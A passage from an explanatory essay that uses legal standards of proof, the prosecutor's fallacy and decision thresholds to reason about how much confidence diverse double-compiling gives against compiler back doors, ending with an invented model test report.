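Courts ask for stronger evidence in some cases than in others. A civil claim usually has to be more likely true than not, a standard known as the balance of probabilities or the preponderance of the evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In 1995 a criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, but the victims' families later won a civil case over the same deaths.

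Legal probabilists think these standards are best understood as probability thresholds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives typical figures of 50% for civil cases and 95% for criminal ones. Courts have mostly avoided numbers, and some judges think any attempt to define reasonable doubt makes it less clear.

The best-known objection comes from examples like one Charles Nesson published in 1979. A hundred prisoners are in a yard, and 99 of them kill a guard while the other takes no part. If the authorities pick one prisoner at random and put him on trial, there is a 99% chance he is guilty. Most people still think it would be wrong to convict him on that evidence alone.

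The running example has the same feature. Before any test, the compiler has a 99% chance of being clean, which is above the 95% threshold, but nobody would say it has been proved clean.

Some probabilists reply that people are biased against statistics, and that eyewitnesses, whom juries readily believe, are often wrong. Others look at the likelihood ratio. A prosecutor could present the 99% figure against any of the prisoners, guilty or innocent, so its likelihood ratio is arguably 1, although other scholars dispute this. Lee-Stronach (2023), in *Just Probabilities*, defends thresholds but argues that finding the right probabilities requires causal reasoning as well as statistics.

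The reply about likelihood ratios works well for compilers. The 99% applies to any compiler of that kind, but a pass is evidence about this particular one, because a corrupt compiler would probably have failed. A tester should therefore report both the posterior, which a user needs to make a decision, and the likelihood ratio, which shows how much of the posterior came from the test.

Other critics reject thresholds or want to add to them. Dale Nance argues that a verdict needs reasonably complete evidence, and Georgi Gardiner argues that it should rule out every relevant way of being wrong, even the improbable ones. A tester who never asked where the assembler came from would fail both requirements, even with a good posterior. Probabilists can raise m to account for anything the tester didn't examine, but readers can check that adjustment only if the report lists what the tester examined.

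### Corroboration

Lawyers call support for the same claim from independent witnesses corroboration. Probabilists model it by multiplying the witnesses' likelihood ratios, and a tester would combine independent passing results the same way.

The trial of Sally Clark, a British mother whose two baby sons died in 1996 and 1998, shows what can happen when events are wrongly assumed to be independent. A paediatrician testified that a child in a family like hers had a 1 in 8,543 chance of dying from sudden infant death syndrome. He squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. But a genetic or environmental cause could affect both children, so the first death made a second more likely. The jury convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

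People in court have also confused the two directions of a conditional probability, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose that blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and 5% of unrelated people would match too. If the prior chance that the blood is the defendant's is 1%, the match raises it to only about 17%, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who commits the fallacy would put it at 95%. Readers of a DDC report could make the same mistake with an m of 5%, which is the chance that a corrupt compiler passes. The chance that a compiler that passed is corrupt is about a hundred times smaller in the example.

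### Where the legal comparison fails

The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants others to rely on a compiler. Criminal courts presume that a defendant is innocent, so doubt leads to an acquittal. Applying that rule to compilers would mean using any compiler that nobody had shown to be corrupt.

A trial also has someone whose job is to challenge the evidence. In DDC, the same person often chooses the trusted compiler, runs the test and interprets the result. Testers can correct this by asking a colleague to argue that the passing result is wrong. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) includes this kind of challenge among its four ways of judging confidence in a safety or security claim, along with logical soundness, probability and remaining risks.

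A tester who isn't satisfied with the evidence from DDC can design another test, as an auditor can, whereas a court has to reach a verdict on the evidence the parties bring.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

If a tester ran DDC three times and wrongly assumed that the tests were independent, the calculation would give a chance of corruption close to one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a figure like this is suspect even if nobody has noticed a mistake. It is the probability of the event if the argument is sound, and the argument may not be. If X is the event and A is "the argument is sound", then:

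P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the compiler is corrupt although it passed. Suppose that the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, and that if it does, the passes are worth nothing and the chance of corruption goes back to the 1% prior. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

This is about 1 in 91,000, or 11 times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. To defend "one in a million", the tester would have to show that corruption would be very unlikely even if it were wrong. In this example, P(X | not A) would have to be well below 0.1%.

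The correction hardly matters for less extreme figures. After one pass, it raises the chance of corruption only from 0.051% to 0.052%.

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying. These rates may not apply to compiler tests, but testers are probably not far more reliable.

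"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into its theory, model and calculations to find where an error is likely. For DDC, the theory consists of Wheeler's proofs and the rules of probability, which are probably sound. A serious mistake is most likely in the model, which is the tester's account of the trusted base and of what could defeat several tests at once. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. A tester who doesn't list the shell as part of the trusted base makes the same kind of mistake.

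When the reported risk is moderate, an error in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But if the reported risk is one in a million, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 paper on how courts should treat such estimates, mentions a more extreme case. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in any argument for such a number is vastly greater than the number itself.

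Some chance of error remains in every analysis, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge, but a second, independent argument reduces it, so the problem is not hopeless. For DDC, this means having somebody else draw up the inventory and redo the calculation. Repeating the same test wouldn't help, because it would leave the analysis unchanged.

### How the stakes set the threshold

Suppose a user has to accept or reject a compiler that has a probability p of being corrupt. Let W be the cost of accepting a corrupt compiler and R the cost of rejecting a clean one. The average cost of a mistake is p × W if the user accepts and (1 − p) × R if the user rejects. Accepting is therefore better if:

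p / (1 − p) < R / W

Legal probabilists derive thresholds for courts in the same way. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the chance of guilt is above 90%.

The losses below are invented. For the hobby project, accepting a corrupt compiler would mean replacing a computer and recovering some stolen accounts, and rejecting a clean one would waste an evening. The critical system might be a payment network. The chances of corruption come from the running example.

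| | Hobby project | Critical system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of accepting a corrupt compiler | $10,000 | $1 billion |
| Cost of rejecting a clean one | $50 | $100,000 |
| Highest acceptable chance of corruption | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| No test (1 in 100) | Reject | Reject |
| One pass (1 in 2,000) | Accept | Reject |
| Ten passes that differ only in the trusted compiler (1 in 9,900) | Accept | Reject |
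| Two passes on different operating systems (1 in 12,000) | Accept | Accept |

The hobbyist can stop after one pass. The payment network can accept the compiler after two passes on different operating systems, but not after any number of passes on one machine, because the 1% common cause keeps the risk just above the network's threshold.

Both users need stronger evidence than a 95% criminal standard requires, because that standard would let them accept a compiler with almost a 1 in 20 chance of being corrupt. So a user can't judge whether a pass is good enough from the description "like a legal proof".

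The table assumes that the analysis is right. If the analysis has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, and the prior is also 1%, this alone adds a risk of 1 in 10,000. That uses up the payment network's whole allowance, so no test result could be strong enough until somebody had checked the analysis.

All these inputs are rough, and some readers will distrust any decision based on them. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on high-stakes risks, argues that people who can't avoid a choice have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Rejecting a compiler usually means using another one, which may be corrupt too. If that risk is substantial, R should include it.

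### Does DDC "fully" counter the attack?

Wheeler claims in the title of his dissertation that DDC "fully" counters the trusting trust attack, and readers have argued about that word for years. Wheeler (2013) defended the word against a reader called paulj on LWN, in *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"*.

In paulj's view, DDC only moves trust from one compiler to several, and to the assumption that nobody has corrupted them together. Specialists change employers and try out rival products, so the people behind different compilers may not be independent. He also asked why, if DDC fully counters the attack, there is still a question about how much checking is enough.

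Wheeler answered that an attacker now has to corrupt every compiler involved, in matching ways. He thought people who change jobs were a small risk, because new employees rarely have the necessary access and suppliers usually build their releases on dedicated machines. He compared DDC to hiring an auditor, or two auditors if the stakes are high.

On his website, Wheeler explains the word "fully" more modestly. He needed a title different from that of his 2005 paper, and the dissertation was fuller because it also covered compilers that aren't their own parents.

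In 2022, paulj, in *Compiling Rust with GCC*, objected that making an attack less likely is different from eliminating it. Another reader replied that anyone could start from machine code and build up a trusted compiler. paulj answered that this was Thompson's advice, not DDC. A year later, Jeremiah Orians argued on a mailing list that DDC contributes nothing without proof that one compiler is clean or that the two share no corruption. Wheeler (2023), in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, accepted that DDC depends on the compilers being trustworthy, or at least on their "independence-of-subversion". But he said that testers can make this much more likely, and that compilers built up from a readable seed are an excellent starting point for DDC.

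Orians asks for too much. In the running example, one pass reduced the chance of corruption from 1% to 0.05%, and this required only a judgement, not a proof, that shared corruption was unlikely.

A match lets users rely on a safer assumption, so the claim that trust has only moved is also too strong. Somebody who uses an untested compiler relies on that particular compiler being clean. After a match, if the rest of the trusted base works, they rely only on at least one of the two compilers being free of the shared corruption. They don't have to know which one, as Schneier pointed out in 2006.

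But paulj is right that the remaining risk matters, and that it depends on how independent the checks are. An attacker has to defeat every check, but a single common cause may defeat them all. "Fully" fairly describes what Wheeler set out to provide, a practical way to check a compiler independently, but it would be misleading in a report on a particular compiler, where the reader needs to know how much risk is left.

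### A model report

A report should make a narrow claim, because a broad one combines several claims that could each be false. If a plaintiff shows that two independent claims are each 70% likely to be true, the chance that both are true is only 49%. Similarly, if there is a 2% chance that a compiler's source code contains a back door that reviewers missed, a report that the compiler is "safe" has at least a 2% chance of being wrong, even if diverse double-compiling (DDC) has almost ruled out a mismatch between source and executable.

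The invented report below covers two passes on different operating systems.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The executable of compiler A, version 4.2, with the attached hash, matches its published source code. The claim doesn't cover whether the source code is safe. |
| Trusted base | Compilers B and C with their assemblers, linkers and libraries; Linux for one test and FreeBSD for the other; an x86 processor; a comparison script; a download server; the testers. |
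| Evidence about it | B and C have no known code in common, and their build records don't mention A. The script reported a mismatch when the testers changed one byte. Nobody has proved any of these components correct. The testers ran DDC twice, and it passed both times. |
| Shared weaknesses | Both tests used the same processor, script and download server. The testers estimate a 0.6% chance that one of these would hide a corruption from both tests. |
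| Chance of corruption | Best estimate 1 in 5,600, with a range from 1 in 67,000 to 1 in 150. The range covers priors from 0.1% to 10% and a combined m from 0.5% to 5%. All the figures include a 1% chance that the analysis is worthless. Without that allowance, the two passes divide the odds of corruption by about 125. |
| What would lower it | An independent check of the analysis, or another pass with a different processor, script and download server. |
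| What would raise it | A mismatch in a later test, signs that A helped to build B or C, or news of a break-in at A's supplier. |

The hobbyist could accept compiler A on the best estimate, though not at the most pessimistic end of the range. The payment network should ask for more evidence. Over half of the best estimate comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong, so the network should pay for a second opinion on the analysis before a third test. If the second opinion reduced the chance of a serious error from 1% to 0.1%, the estimate would fall to about 1 in 11,000, just within the network's threshold.
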